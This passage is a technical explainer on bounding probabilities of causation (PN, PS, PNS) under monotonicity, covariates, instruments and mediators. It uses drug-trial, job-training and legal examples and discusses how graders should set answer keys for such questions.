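| What share does the drug save? | PNS | 49% | 27.9% |
| What share does it kill? | Probability of harm | 21% | 0% |
| This patient chose the drug and survived. Did it save them? | PN for survival | 100% | 100% |
| This patient chose the drug and died. Did it kill them? | PN for death | 0% | 0% |
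| This patient avoided the drug and survived. Would it have killed them? | PS for death | 100% | 0% |
| This patient avoided the drug and died. Would it have saved them? | PS for survival | 0% | 100% |
| How much would survival rise if everybody took it instead of nobody? | Average effect | 28 points | 27.9 points |

The drug would kill 21% of men if everybody took it, but it killed none of the men who chose it. If a question asks for the probability that the drug killed a man who chose it and died, the correct answer is 0%, but a grader who used the probability of harm as the answer key would expect 21%.

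Real data will rarely give such exact answers. Dawid and Senn show that the bounds meet only if, in each of the two groups, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one of the treatments. They also give a less extreme survey for the same trial, in which 20% of people take the drug and survive, 50% take it and die, 10% avoid it and survive, and 20% avoid it and die. PNS is then between 0.28 and 0.40, and the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.12.

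### Do treatment decisions need the joint outcomes?

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, whereas a man has a serious decision to make. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a doctor should compare the patient's chance of survival with and without the drug, given what the doctor knows about him. If the doctor knows only that the patient is a man, his chance is 49% with the drug and 21% without it, so he should take it. No other rule based on the same information would save more men.

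A rule that gives extra weight to harm can save fewer lives. Dawid and Senn imagine a doctor who follows "first, do no harm" by treating only when the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, the probability of benefit is 0.49 and the probability of harm is 0.21. Because 0.49 is less than three times 0.21, the doctor would withhold the drug, and 21% of men would survive instead of 49%. (The paper swaps the two probabilities here, but the conclusion holds with the correct ones.) The doctor would treat men if the multiple were below about 2.3. If harm and benefit count equally, the rule always agrees with the average effect, which is the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm.

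Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of harm. A treatment does counterfactual harm if the patient would have done better without it, and interventionist harm if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it. They argue that a policy designed to limit counterfactual harm will in general let more people die than one that only maximizes survival, because it adds a constraint. Nobody could check afterwards whether the policy had limited counterfactual harm, because we never observe the same patient's outcomes both with and without treatment.

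Mueller and Pearl argue for counterfactual harm from the individual patient's point of view. In their trial, 10% of patients die in each arm. Suppose the drug also relieves pain. If it has no effect on anybody's survival, everyone can take it safely. If it saves 10% and kills another 10%, Mueller and Pearl expect people with mild pain to refuse it. But a patient who cannot tell how the drug would affect him has a 10% risk of death in both cases, with or without the drug. He would refuse it only if he minded dying from the drug more than dying from the disease.

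Such a preference seems reasonable in some cases but not others. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil (2025) object that it could lead someone playing Russian roulette to prefer a one-in-six chance of death to a one-in-seven chance. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) applies the same numbers to a judge's decision about bail. One in six defendants would be rearrested if released, and one in seven if the judge required cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm the state causes than to harm it fails to prevent could sensibly choose release. A grader can't treat either choice as correct unless the question specifies how much weight to give harm.

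### Finding the people at risk

In a 2023 reply to Sarvet and Stensrud, Mueller and Pearl argued that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help mathematicians analyze real quantities. Their main evidence was the drug example, where men benefit on average but counterfactual analysis shows that the drug kills 21% of them.

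Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. If the other analysis uses it too, it can also find the drug's average effect separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would avoid it. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among the choosers and raises it by the same amount among the avoiders. An analyst can therefore find the same danger, and also identify who faces it, without using joint outcomes.

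This changes the advice. Mueller and Pearl estimate that 70% of men would survive if doctors could identify those the drug would kill. But the men's own choices already identify them, and the men in the survey, who chose for themselves, survived at the same 70% rate. Women survive more often if all of them take the drug (49%) than if they choose for themselves (40%). A grader who asks "Should this man take the drug?" needs to say whether the man wants it, because the best answer depends on that.

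Sarvet and Stensrud also prove in general that, when the two sources of data describe the same population, the lower bound on the probability of counterfactual harm is above zero exactly when the drug does harm on average among either the choosers or the avoiders. This result covers only whether the data reveal any harm, not how much, so a question about the share of people harmed still needs the counterfactual bounds.

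Dawid and Senn doubt that a trial and a survey ever describe the same population closely enough. They cite TARGET, an arthritis trial made up of two sub-studies with nearly identical protocols, in which patients on the same drug had different outcomes in the two sub-studies. A question writer can stipulate that the populations match only if the data are invented, not taken from published studies.

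### Comparing more than two treatments

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different objection by adding a third option, weak antibiotics, to their tuberculosis example. Of the patients who take them, five-sixths end up with a less resistant infection and one-sixth recover without side effects. That infection is worse than the latent one that most untreated patients keep, but better than the highly resistant one that half the patients on strong antibiotics get.

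Between one-half and two-thirds of people do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and the same range applies to the share who do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. Someone who always prefers the option that helps more people than it harms would therefore have circular preferences.

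The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients do better and ignores how much better they do. It can't occur when the only outcomes are survival and death, so the example doesn't affect the dispute over the men and women. The three ranges also remain valid, and each could serve as the answer key for a question about two treatments. The circle is a problem for a question such as "Which treatment is best?" Average outcomes alone don't settle that question either. Sawant and Stensrud show that any order of the three treatments is possible, depending on how much value each outcome gets, so the question has to state those values.

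Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual preferences against the charge of inconsistency by proving that they can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, if each option's description includes what would have happened under the alternatives. "Strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" are then different options, so the preferences don't form a circle. This removes the contradiction, but a doctor still can't turn the pairwise comparisons into one ranking of the drugs.

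### Outcomes that depend on chance

Dawid and Senn also question whether potential outcomes exist. They argue that a patient can have a definite outcome under a treatment he never gets only if the future is already fixed, and that even then nobody knows enough to predict that outcome.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which outcomes still depend on chance after all causes are known. Each patient then has one probability of recovering with treatment and another without it. They prove that, without further assumptions, these models allow the same joint distributions of treatment and potential outcomes as the usual deterministic models. The bounds on PN, PS and PNS therefore stay the same, and a grader can use them without taking a position on determinism.

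The meaning of harm changes when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a useless drug, and the two outcomes are independent. The drug then "harms" 25% of patients and "benefits" another 25% by luck alone. Someone who wants to give harm extra weight may therefore want a smaller weight in such a model.

Watson and Beckers also dispute the claim that bounds are too vague to guide treatment. In the drug example, the probability of benefit equals the probability of harm plus 0.28. A rule that recommends treatment when benefit is more than three times as likely as harm therefore recommends it when the probability of harm is below 0.14. The trial alone puts that probability between 0 and 0.21, which leaves the decision open. But in Dawid and Senn's less extreme survey, it is at most 0.12, so the rule recommends treatment even though the exact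 probability is unknown. A grader can likewise mark a yes-or-no answer when the whole range falls on one side of a stated threshold.

This answers the complaint about vagueness but not the ethical one, as Watson and Beckers acknowledge. For the original men, the probability of harm is exactly 0.21. The rule gives a definite recommendation to withhold the drug, but fewer of the men survive without it.

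### Counterfactual questions with a single answer

Some questions about what would have happened do have a single answer. To see which, suppose that every man in the trial's population takes the drug, and give each man a score that depends on his response type: A if he always survives, B if he benefits, H if the drug harms him and N if he never survives. As before, if b is the share who benefit, the shares of the four types are 0.49 − b, b, b − 0.28 and 0.79 − b. The average score is

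0.49A − 0.28H + 0.79N + b(B + H − A − N).

The trial doesn't reveal b, but b drops out when B + H = A + N. The average score is then point-identified.

| What the score counts | A | B | H | N | Average from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men saved minus men killed | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Men who would have survived without the drug | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Men saved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
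| Men saved minus three times the men killed | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −0.14 to 0.28 |

Under this condition, the score is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the outcome with the drug and one that depends only on the outcome without it. Each arm of the trial gives the average of one part. Scores of this form are called additive counterfactual utilities. Koch and colleagues report a 2025 theorem by Koch and Imai that extends the result to any number of treatments and outcomes. Under the theorem, the expected value is point-identified for every possible population if and only if the utility is additive. The theorem assumes that treatment is random, or at least unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics.

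*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies additive utilities to bail decisions. Two defendants may both get cash bail and avoid rearrest, although only one would have been rearrested if released. An additive utility can count bail as a mistake for the defendant who would not have been rearrested. Suppose that a rearrest costs 1 and that imposing bail on someone who would not have been rearrested after release costs r. With the rates from the Russian roulette example, the average cost is 1/7 + 5r/6 for bail and 1/6 for release, so bail is better only if r is below 1/35. The question "How large can r be before release becomes the better choice?" is about counterfactual mistakes, and its answer key is a single number, 1/35.

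With two options, a utility that ignores counterfactuals can always produce the same ranking as an additive one. Here the judge could drop the penalty for unnecessary bail and instead add r for each released defendant who is not rearrested. With three or more options, additive utilities can express some preferences that ordinary ones can't. Imai and colleagues study judges in Utah who choose among release, low bail, high bail and detention.

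An additive utility cannot depend on how the two outcomes combine in the same person. The question "What share of the men who take the drug would have survived without it?" has a key of 21%, while "What share of them survive only because of it?" has a range of 28% to 49%. A test writer who wants a point key can ask the first question instead of the second, but a grader can't use the first question's key to mark answers to the second.

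### Decisions and attribution

Dawid and Senn's argument concerns treatments that a doctor has yet to choose. When a woman asks whether a drug killed her husband, her question is counterfactual, and predicting the treatment or the outcome would not help her because both are in the past. Dawid accepts this distinction in practice, since he co-wrote the paper that bounds the probability that aspirin cured Ann.

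Sarvet and Stensrud try to extend the case against counterfactuals to the law. Courts ask whether a patient would have been harmed "but for" the doctor's action. Sarvet and Stensrud take this to mean that a doctor is liable only if the patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to survive without it, which two ordinary predictions can express. This reading fits malpractice rulings that require certainty, but not those that require only a relative risk above 2.

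The drug raises men's survival by 28 points, but this average effect doesn't show whether it killed the widow's husband. If he got the drug in the trial, the probability that it killed him is between 0% and 41%, because 51% of men die on the drug and it kills at most 21% of men. If he chose it himself and resembled the men in the survey, the probability is 0%.

Everyday wording can mix the two kinds of question. Suppose a man avoided the drug and died. "Should he have taken the drug?" may be about whether he made a good decision. If all he knew was the trial's result, he should have taken it, because the drug offered a 49% chance of survival instead of 21%. The question may also be about whether the drug would have saved him, and the combined data show that it would not have. A question writer has to choose one meaning and state it in the question, or a system that correctly answers the other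 one will lose marks.

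## Narrowing the bounds with assumptions and covariates

Even a carefully worded question can have a range too wide to be useful. If the key for PN runs from 0 to 1, every answer passes. A question writer can narrow the range by making assumptions about how people choose or respond to a treatment, or by using data on more variables. The economist Charles Manski, who developed much of partial identification, starts with the data alone, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports the range at each step, so readers can see how much of a conclusion depends on each assumption.

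### What the data show without assumptions

Bellot applies this approach to a small table about job training. Each entry is a share of everyone in the data. People chose for themselves whether to take the training.

| | Not employed | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the training | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Took the training | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Nobody ran an experiment here, so even the average effect is uncertain. P(y_x) is the employment rate if everybody took the training. People who took it and have a job contribute 0.35 to this rate. The half who didn't take it might all have been unemployed with training, or all employed, so P(y_x) is between 0.35 and 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85.

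The same reasoning gives bounds on P(y_x'), the rate if nobody took the training. People who didn't take the training and have jobs contribute 0.20, and the half who took it could add anything from 0 to 0.50, so the rate is between 0.20 and 0.70. The average effect is P(y_x) − P(y_x'). Its lower bound is 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35, using the lowest P(y_x) and the highest P(y_x'). Its upper bound is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, using the highest P(y_x) and the lowest P(y_x').

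Manski derived these bounds in 1990. The range for the average effect is always exactly 1 wide, because the range for P(y_x) is as wide as the share of people who didn't take the treatment, the range for P(y_x') is as wide as the share who did, and the two shares add up to 1. Without data, the average effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. But the range always includes 0, because its lower end, −[P(x, y') + P(x', y)], is never positive and its upper end, P(x, y) + P(x', y'), is never negative. So without further assumptions, we can't tell from observational data whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

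### Adding assumptions one at a time

Suppose that training never leaves anyone unemployed who would have had a job without it. Manski calls this assumption monotone treatment response, and researchers who study probabilities of causation call it monotonicity. The 20% who have jobs without training would then also have them with it, so P(y_x) is at least 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. Its upper end stays at 0.85. The 15% who took the training and are unemployed would also be unemployed without it, so P(y_x') is at most 0.55. The average effect is now between 0 and 0.65. The lower end of 0 is not evidence that training is harmless, because it follows from assuming that training harms no one.

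Another assumption, monotone treatment selection, is that takers would do at least as well on average as avoiders if everyone had the training, and also if no one did. This might hold if more motivated people sign up. With training, 70% of takers have jobs (0.35/0.50), so at most 70% of avoiders would have jobs if trained. Without training, 40% of avoiders have jobs, so at least 40% of takers would have jobs if untrained. The average effect is then at most 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, the difference between the two groups' employment rates.

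Exogeneity is the stronger assumption that takers and avoiders would respond alike, which makes the average effect exactly 0.30. Bellot's package gives the ranges for P(y_x) in the first four rows below, and the rest of the table follows from the same arguments.

| Assumption | P(y_x) | Average effect | PNS | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 to 0.85 | −0.35 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.65 | 0 to 1 |
| Monotone response | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.65 | 0 to 1 |
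| Monotone selection | 0.35 to 0.70 | −0.35 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.86 |
| Monotone response and selection | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.43 |
| Exogeneity | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| Exogeneity and monotone response | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

An assumption can narrow the range for one quantity without affecting another. Monotone response rules out negative average effects, but on its own it does not change the bounds on PNS or PN. Combined with exogeneity, it reduces both to single numbers. A question writer should therefore calculate how an assumption affects the quantity in the question before adding that assumption to the key.

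An analyst can also make an assumption weaker than exogeneity. Half of all people took the training, so under exogeneity half of those who would have a job if trained took it, and so did half of those who would not. A weaker assumption is that between 25% and 75% of each group took it. The 35% of people who took the training and found work are then at most three-quarters of everyone who would have a job if trained, so P(y_x) is at least 0.35/0.75, or 0.467. The 15% who took it and found no work are at most three-quarters of everyone who would be unemployed if trained, so that group is at least 20% of the population and P(y_x) is at most 0.80. Bellot's package gives the same range. By varying the 25% and 75% limits, an analyst can find how far exogeneity would have to fail before a conclusion changed.

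### Instruments

Researchers sometimes have an instrument, which is a variable that changes how many people take a treatment, has no other influence on the outcome, and is unrelated to how people would respond to the treatment. In another of Bellot's examples, the instrument is a random offer that encourages people to enroll in a program.

| | Enrolled, has the outcome | Enrolled, lacks it | Did not enroll | Range for P(y_x) |
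|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | 28.3% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 0.283 to 0.615 |
| Not offered | 11.3% | 26.6% | 62.1% | 0.113 to 0.734 |

The last column repeats Manski's calculation within each row. Because the offer was random and affects the outcome only through enrollment, P(y_x) must be the same in both groups, so it must lie where the two ranges overlap, from 0.283 to 0.615. If we pool the groups instead, the range is 0.154 to 0.705. For some other data, a linear program can narrow the range further than the overlap does.

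The offer would be a poor instrument if it also encouraged people who never enrolled to look for help elsewhere, or if a counselor had made offers to the people most likely to succeed. *Monotone Instrumental Variables* notes that researchers often disagree about whether the assumptions behind an instrument are credible in a given application.

A monotone instrumental variable requires only the assumption that one group would respond at least as well as the other on average, rather than equally well (Manski and Pepper, *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*). In the counselor example, we could assume that people with offers would do at least as well in the program as people without. The upper end for people without offers then falls from 0.734 to 0.615, but their lower end stays at 0.113. Since 76% of people had no offer, the average over both groups is between 0.154 and 0.615. The weaker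 assumption gives the same upper end as the random offer but does not raise the lower end. Monotone treatment selection is the special case in which the monotone instrument is the treatment people chose.

### The returns to schooling

In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper used these assumptions to study the effect of schooling on wages, with data on white men from the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. Monotone response means that more schooling never lowers anyone's wage. Monotone selection means that, at any given level of schooling, people who chose more schooling would earn at least as much on average as people who chose less. For the monotone instrument, they used scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, assuming that people with higher scores would earn at least as much on average as people with lower scores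 at every level of schooling.

The test score narrowed the range very little on its own. Together with monotone response and monotone selection, it gave fairly tight bounds.

Okumura and Usui (2014) used the same survey in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, but instead of using the test score they assumed diminishing returns, meaning that each further year of schooling raises a person's wage by no more than the year before. In the working-paper version, they estimate that a year of college raises wages by at most 0.087 on average over four years, or roughly 9% a year. Their upper bounds for returns at particular points in college range from 0.079 to 0.133. They report that these upper bounds are substantially lower than those from monotone response and selection alone. The lower bound is still 0, by assumption.

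A critic could reasonably reject the extra assumption of diminishing returns. If employers pay for the degree itself, the final year of college may raise wages more than the third year did. The 9% upper bound would then be unreliable, but the higher upper bound from monotone response and selection could still hold.

Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables*, Manski and Pepper (2000) therefore recommend considering weaker, more credible assumptions, even though the answer is then a range.

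### Ann's death and the risk-ratio rule

Courts face the same trade-off when they decide whether a product caused an injury. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2016) describes another case, in which Ann took a drug and died, and her children sue the manufacturer. In a randomized trial, 30 of 100 people who got the drug died, compared with 12 of 100 who did not. A civil court usually asks whether the drug more likely than not killed her, that is, whether PN is above one half.

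The death rates match the recovery rates in the aspirin trial, so the same calculation applies. If Ann resembles the people in the trial and exogeneity holds, the drug causes at least 18 of every 30 deaths among people who take it, so PN is between 0.60 and 1.

The lower end equals 1 − 1/RR, where the risk ratio RR is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. Here RR is 30/12 = 2.5. The lower end exceeds one half whenever RR exceeds 2, which is the basis of the courts' rule. Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, warn that an RR of 2 or less does not imply that PN is one half or less. If the death rates were 30% and 20%, RR would be 1.5 and PN could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. These bounds would not prove the plaintiff's case, but they would not show that the drug probably did not kill Ann either.

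Under monotonicity the rule works in both directions, because PN equals 1 − 1/RR, which is above one half exactly when RR is above 2. A court that takes a risk ratio below 2 as proof that a drug probably did not cause a death is therefore relying on monotonicity, whether or not anyone has stated it. Monotonicity here means that the drug never saves anyone who would otherwise have died, which may be reasonable to assume about a headache pill but would be strange to assume about a cancer drug.

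The rule also depends on exogeneity. If Ann chose the drug herself, PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1 based on the trial alone. Dawid and colleagues add observational data in which 18 of 100 people who took the drug died, as did 24 of 100 who did not. Without the drug, 12% of these 200 people, or 24, would be expected to die. The 24 deaths among people who did not take it already account for that total, so none of the 18 takers who died would have died without the drug. PN is therefore 1, as in the lawsuit over Mr. A.

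| Data and Ann's choice | PN without monotonicity | PN with monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, with exogeneity | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 |
| Trial only, and Ann chose the drug | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Trial and observational data, and Ann chose as those people did | 1 | 1 |

When both kinds of data are available, monotonicity sets PN equal to the lower end of Tian and Pearl's range. The assumption makes no difference in the last row because the two ends are already equal.

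A trial can refute monotonicity by showing a lower death rate with the drug, but it can't confirm it. Dawid and colleagues call the assumption "strong, perhaps overstrong" for this reason. In an example from the 2018 paper, half the population has some characteristic S, and 60% of them die with the drug and none without it. In the other half, nobody dies with the drug and 24% die without it. The overall death rates are again 30% and 12%. But the only people who die after taking the drug are people with S, all of whom would have lived without it, so the drug certainly killed Ann. Monotonicity is false here because the drug saves 24% of the people without S. An answer key of exactly 0.60 would mark the correct answer, a probability of 1, wrong, even though the overall trial results are consistent with monotonicity.

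Even when everyone accepts the assumptions, a range may not settle a lawsuit. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the evidence places PN between 0.4 and 0.8.

### Covariates

The characteristic S is a covariate, a recorded feature of each person such as age or sex. Covariates can narrow the range without an assumption as strong as monotonicity. Dawid and colleagues give another example, a trial of a treatment that helps people recover, in which a covariate divides the participants into two equal groups.

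| | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| People with the covariate | 60% | 12% |
| People without it | 12% | 24% |
| Everybody | 36% | 18% |

If the trial had not recorded the covariate, the risk ratio of 2 would give a PN between 0.50 and 1 for someone who recovered after treatment. If we know she has the covariate, her group's risk ratio is 5 and PN is at least 0.80. If we know she lacks it, PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

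The trial's records raise the lower bound on PN even if we don't know her covariate. Of every 100 treated people, 36 recover, and 30 of those have the covariate. At most 6 of the 30 would have recovered untreated, so the treatment is responsible for at least 24 of the 36 recoveries, and PN is at least 0.67. The overall figures gave only 0.50 because the treatment reduces recoveries among people without the covariate, which offsets part of the gain in the other group.

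The general method is to calculate the bounds within each group, or stratum, and average them. For PN, the weights are each stratum's share of the treated people who had the outcome. The averaged bounds are never wider than the bounds without strata, and they are narrower only if some stratum's bound comes from a different term of the formula than the overall bound does.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) applies the method to 192 breast-cancer patients. The "treatment" is a high receptor level, the outcome is death, and the strata are the disease stages at diagnosis.

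| Stage | Deaths with a high receptor level | Deaths with a low receptor level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 55 | 2 of 12 |
| 2 | 17 of 74 | 9 of 22 |
| 3 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 14 |

PNS is the share of patients who would die with a high level and survive with a low one. Death rates are lower with a high level at every stage, so the lower bound is 0 with or without strata. The upper bound falls from 0.237 to 0.168, entirely because of stage 3. In that stage, 60% of patients with a high level died, and only 14% of patients with a low level survived. At most 14% of stage 3 patients can therefore count toward PNS, whereas the calculation without strata allowed up to 60%.

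The upper bound on PN falls from 1 to 0.778, and the lower bound stays at 0. Of the 31 patients who died with a high level, 9 were in stage 3, and only about 2 of those 9 could have survived with a low level. At most about 24 of the 31 deaths can therefore be due to the high level.

This improvement depends on just two survivors among 14 patients. With three survivors, the upper bound on PNS would have been 0.179. Kuroki and Cai also assume that, within each stage, patients with high and low receptor levels would respond alike. That may be false if, for example, receptor level affects how far a tumor has spread by diagnosis.

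*Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) shows that the gain can be much larger. In its invented study, 68% of patients who chose a drug recovered, compared with 54% of those who avoided it. But 88% of male takers recovered compared with 98% of male avoiders, and 1% of female takers compared with 11% of female avoiders. The drug looks good overall only because men recover more often and are more likely to take it. If sex accounts for all relevant differences between takers and avoiders, the range for PNS is 0 to 0.297 when the analyst uses sex only to estimate the two overall recovery rates, but 0 to about 0.015 when the analyst calculates the bounds separately for men and women. Hardly any men fail to recover without the drug and hardly any women recover with it, so it can help very few of either.

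The paper rounds this upper end to 0.01. A grader who used the rounded figure would fail an answer of 1.3%, even though that answer fits the data.

Another of their examples shows why the question must include what we know about the person. A vaccine trial covers two ancestry groups of equal size. With the vaccine, 75% of the first group and 25% of the second survive. Without it, 20% of the first and 60% of the second survive.

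| What we know | Range for PNS |
|---|---|
| Overall survival rates only | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Rates by ancestry, but not this person's ancestry | 0.275 to 0.50 |
| The person has the first ancestry | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| The person has the second ancestry | 0 to 0.25 |

Neither ancestry group's range overlaps the population's range. The population's PNS is an average of one group's high value and the other's low value, so it doesn't match the chance of benefiting in either group. If a question mentions a person's ancestry and the grader uses the population's range, it will mark every correct answer wrong.

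### Mediators and partly known causal graphs

Variables that the treatment affects need different handling. Mueller and colleagues exclude them from the strata because setting the treatment could change them, and a trial then can't measure the rates that the formula needs. Kuroki and Cai allow intermediate variables as covariates in their formula, but they don't explain how to get those rates from a trial.

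A mediator is a variable through which the treatment acts, and bounds that use one have their own formulas. Suppose that the drug in Ann's case can kill only by causing a reaction. The reaction occurs in 25% of people who take the drug and 2.5% of people who don't. Of people with the reaction, 90% die, compared with 10% of the others. These figures produce the same death rates as before, 30% and 12%.

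The drug can kill someone only by changing whether they have the reaction, and only if that change determines whether they die. It can cause the reaction in at most 25% of people, and the reaction can be fatal to at most 90% of those, which gives 22.5%. The drug could also prevent a reaction that would have saved someone, which adds at most 2.5% × 10%, or 0.25%. The drug therefore kills at most 22.75% of people. Since 30% die with the drug, PN is at most 0.2275/0.30, or 0.76. The lower bound remains 0.60, and Dawid and colleagues prove that data on a mediator of this kind never raise it.

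Multiplying 25% by 90% is valid only if we also assume that the drug's effect on a person's chance of a reaction is unrelated to the reaction's effect on that person. Frail patients might be more likely both to react to the drug and to be harmed by the reaction, and then the limit of 0.76 could be wrong.

Most drugs also act in ways that bypass the mediator, which makes the mediator less informative. Murtas and colleagues derive an upper limit on PN for this case and give two examples. In one, using the mediator lowers the limit from 1 to 0.81. In the other, their formula gives 0.95, but ignoring the mediator gives 0.88. Both limits are valid, so an analyst should calculate both and use the smaller.

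Researchers often know only part of the causal graph and have data on each covariate from a different source. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, combine such fragments by adding them to the linear program as further equations. One table might give outcomes by age and another by sex, with no table that includes both. Xie and Li tested the method on 1,000 random populations for each graph:

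| Available information | Average width for PNS |
|---|---|
| Six covariates: using none of them | 0.397 |
| Six covariates: using the best one for each bound | 0.325 |
| Six covariates: using all six tables | 0.317 |
| A confounder and a mediator: using neither | 0.283 |
| A confounder and a mediator: using only the confounder | 0.242 |
| A confounder and a mediator: using both | 0.231 |

Most of the improvement came from one well-chosen covariate, and one informative covariate is usually enough for a test question. Adding the mediator narrowed the range in only 245 of the 1,000 populations, and it turns the linear program into a polynomial one.

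An assumption about one part of a graph can also narrow the bounds when an assumption about the overall effect does not. Bellot's example with an intermediate variable W uses the job-training table, and the diagram alone gave an upper end of 0.60 for PNS. If training also never lowers W, the upper end falls to 0.45. Assuming only that training never causes anyone to lose a job left it at 0.65.

### Learning strata from the data

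Stratifying becomes impractical with many covariates. Fifteen yes-or-no features define 32,768 combinations. Deja cites a simulation with five million experimental and five million observational records in which only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both datasets. In a survey with dozens of questions, nearly every respondent would be the only one in their stratum.

The obvious remedy is to merge similar people into larger strata. Deja proves that any grouping gives valid bounds in the population if it uses only covariates measured before treatment. Merging strata can never narrow the bounds, but it does not widen them if the same lower term and the same upper term apply to everyone in the merged stratum. Each bound on PNS comes from one of four terms, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs, so 16 strata are always enough to match the range from the full set of covariates.

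An analyst doesn't know in advance which terms apply to whom, so Deja's method uses each person's covariates to estimate how likely they are to choose the treatment and to have the outcome under each condition. It then uses the information bottleneck technique to group people into a few strata that preserve as much of this information as possible. To keep chance results from influencing the grouping, it forms the strata with one part of the sample and calculates the bounds with the other.

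Deja tested the method in simulations where people belonged to three hidden types. With 1,500 participants, the learned strata achieved 80% to 85% of the narrowing that the full covariates allow. They also did so when the most obvious differences between people were unrelated to the treatment's effect. Ordinary clustering of the covariates failed in that case, but ordinary clustering of the *estimated probabilities* gave bound widths within 0.003 of those from the learned strata. The gain therefore comes from grouping people by how they choose and respond, and the grouping technique matters little.

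These results depend on a demanding design, in which researchers assign some participants to a treatment at random and let others choose. The method assumes that a treatment works equally well whether it is assigned or chosen. Deja's evidence on how well the strata work in samples also comes from simulated populations, where the true probabilities are available for comparison.

### Which assumptions belong in the answer key

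Some assumptions come from the question itself. If the question includes the fact that a lottery decided who got the drug, the answer key should include exogeneity. If the data are invented, the question writer can add monotonicity too, but has to state it in words that fit the outcome. For Ann, the writer would have to state that the drug never saves anyone who would have died without it.

With real data, stating an assumption in the question does not make it true. Suppose a grader assumes monotonicity and sets the answer key for Ann at 60%. A system that answers 80% fails, even though its answer is consistent with the trial and with exogeneity. It fails only because it did not assume monotonicity, which was not stated in the question and which no trial could confirm.

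The grader can avoid this by making the assumption a condition of both the question and the key: "If the drug never saves anyone who would otherwise have died, what is the probability that it killed Ann?" The answer is 0.60 whether or not the assumption is true of the drug. The same trial also supports a second question without the condition, with a key of 0.60 to 1. Keeping the two keys separate lets graders score answers without settling expert disagreements about the assumption.

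An unconditional key should include only assumptions that the question states or the study's design guarantees, because a false assumption can make the key reject correct answers, while omitting a true one only makes it more lenient.

The same rule applies to covariates and mediators. In the study where men and women responded very differently, an answer key of 0 to 0.015 is fair only if the question includes the figures for each sex and the assumption that sex accounts for the differences between takers and avoiders. A system given only the overall recovery rates of 68% and 54% could properly answer 20%.

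## Checking the data and allowing for sampling error

An answer key with sensible assumptions can still mark correct answers wrong, because its frequencies may come from mismatched studies or too few people. A grader who combines an experiment with observational data should check, in order, whether both studies describe the same people, whether one population could have produced both sets of frequencies, and whether any lower bound exceeds its upper bound. The grader must then allow for sampling error.

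### Matching the two studies

Tian and Pearl's formulas require the experimental and observational data to describe the same population, but trials often exclude patients who appear in ordinary medical records, such as people with a second illness. Even similar protocols do not guarantee matching populations, as Dawid and Senn's example of the TARGET arthritis trial showed.

The formulas also assume that a treatment has the same effect whether people choose it or a researcher assigns it. Deja notes that this assumption fails if, for example, people do better because they are pleased to get the treatment they prefer.

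Researchers can collect both kinds of data in one study by randomly selecting which participants may choose their treatment, as Deja's method requires. Deja cites a study of partisan media that used this design with a national online sample of 7,298 people. Random selection makes the groups comparable, but a treatment may still work better or worse when people choose it than when it is assigned to them. Some preference trials randomize only the people who consent to it, so those who choose their treatment may differ from the rest.

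### Two inequalities

Observational data alone already limit what an experiment can find, as they limited the employment rates in the job-training example. Written for any treatment and outcome, those limits are Tian and Pearl's two conditions:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ 1 − P(x, y')

P(x', y) ≤ P(y_x') ≤ 1 − P(x', y')

If the data violate either condition by more than sampling error can explain, no single population could have produced both studies. The samples may come from different populations, assigning a treatment may itself affect the outcome, or the records may contain errors. The violation doesn't show which of these is the cause, so the grader should not use the key until the cause is clear.

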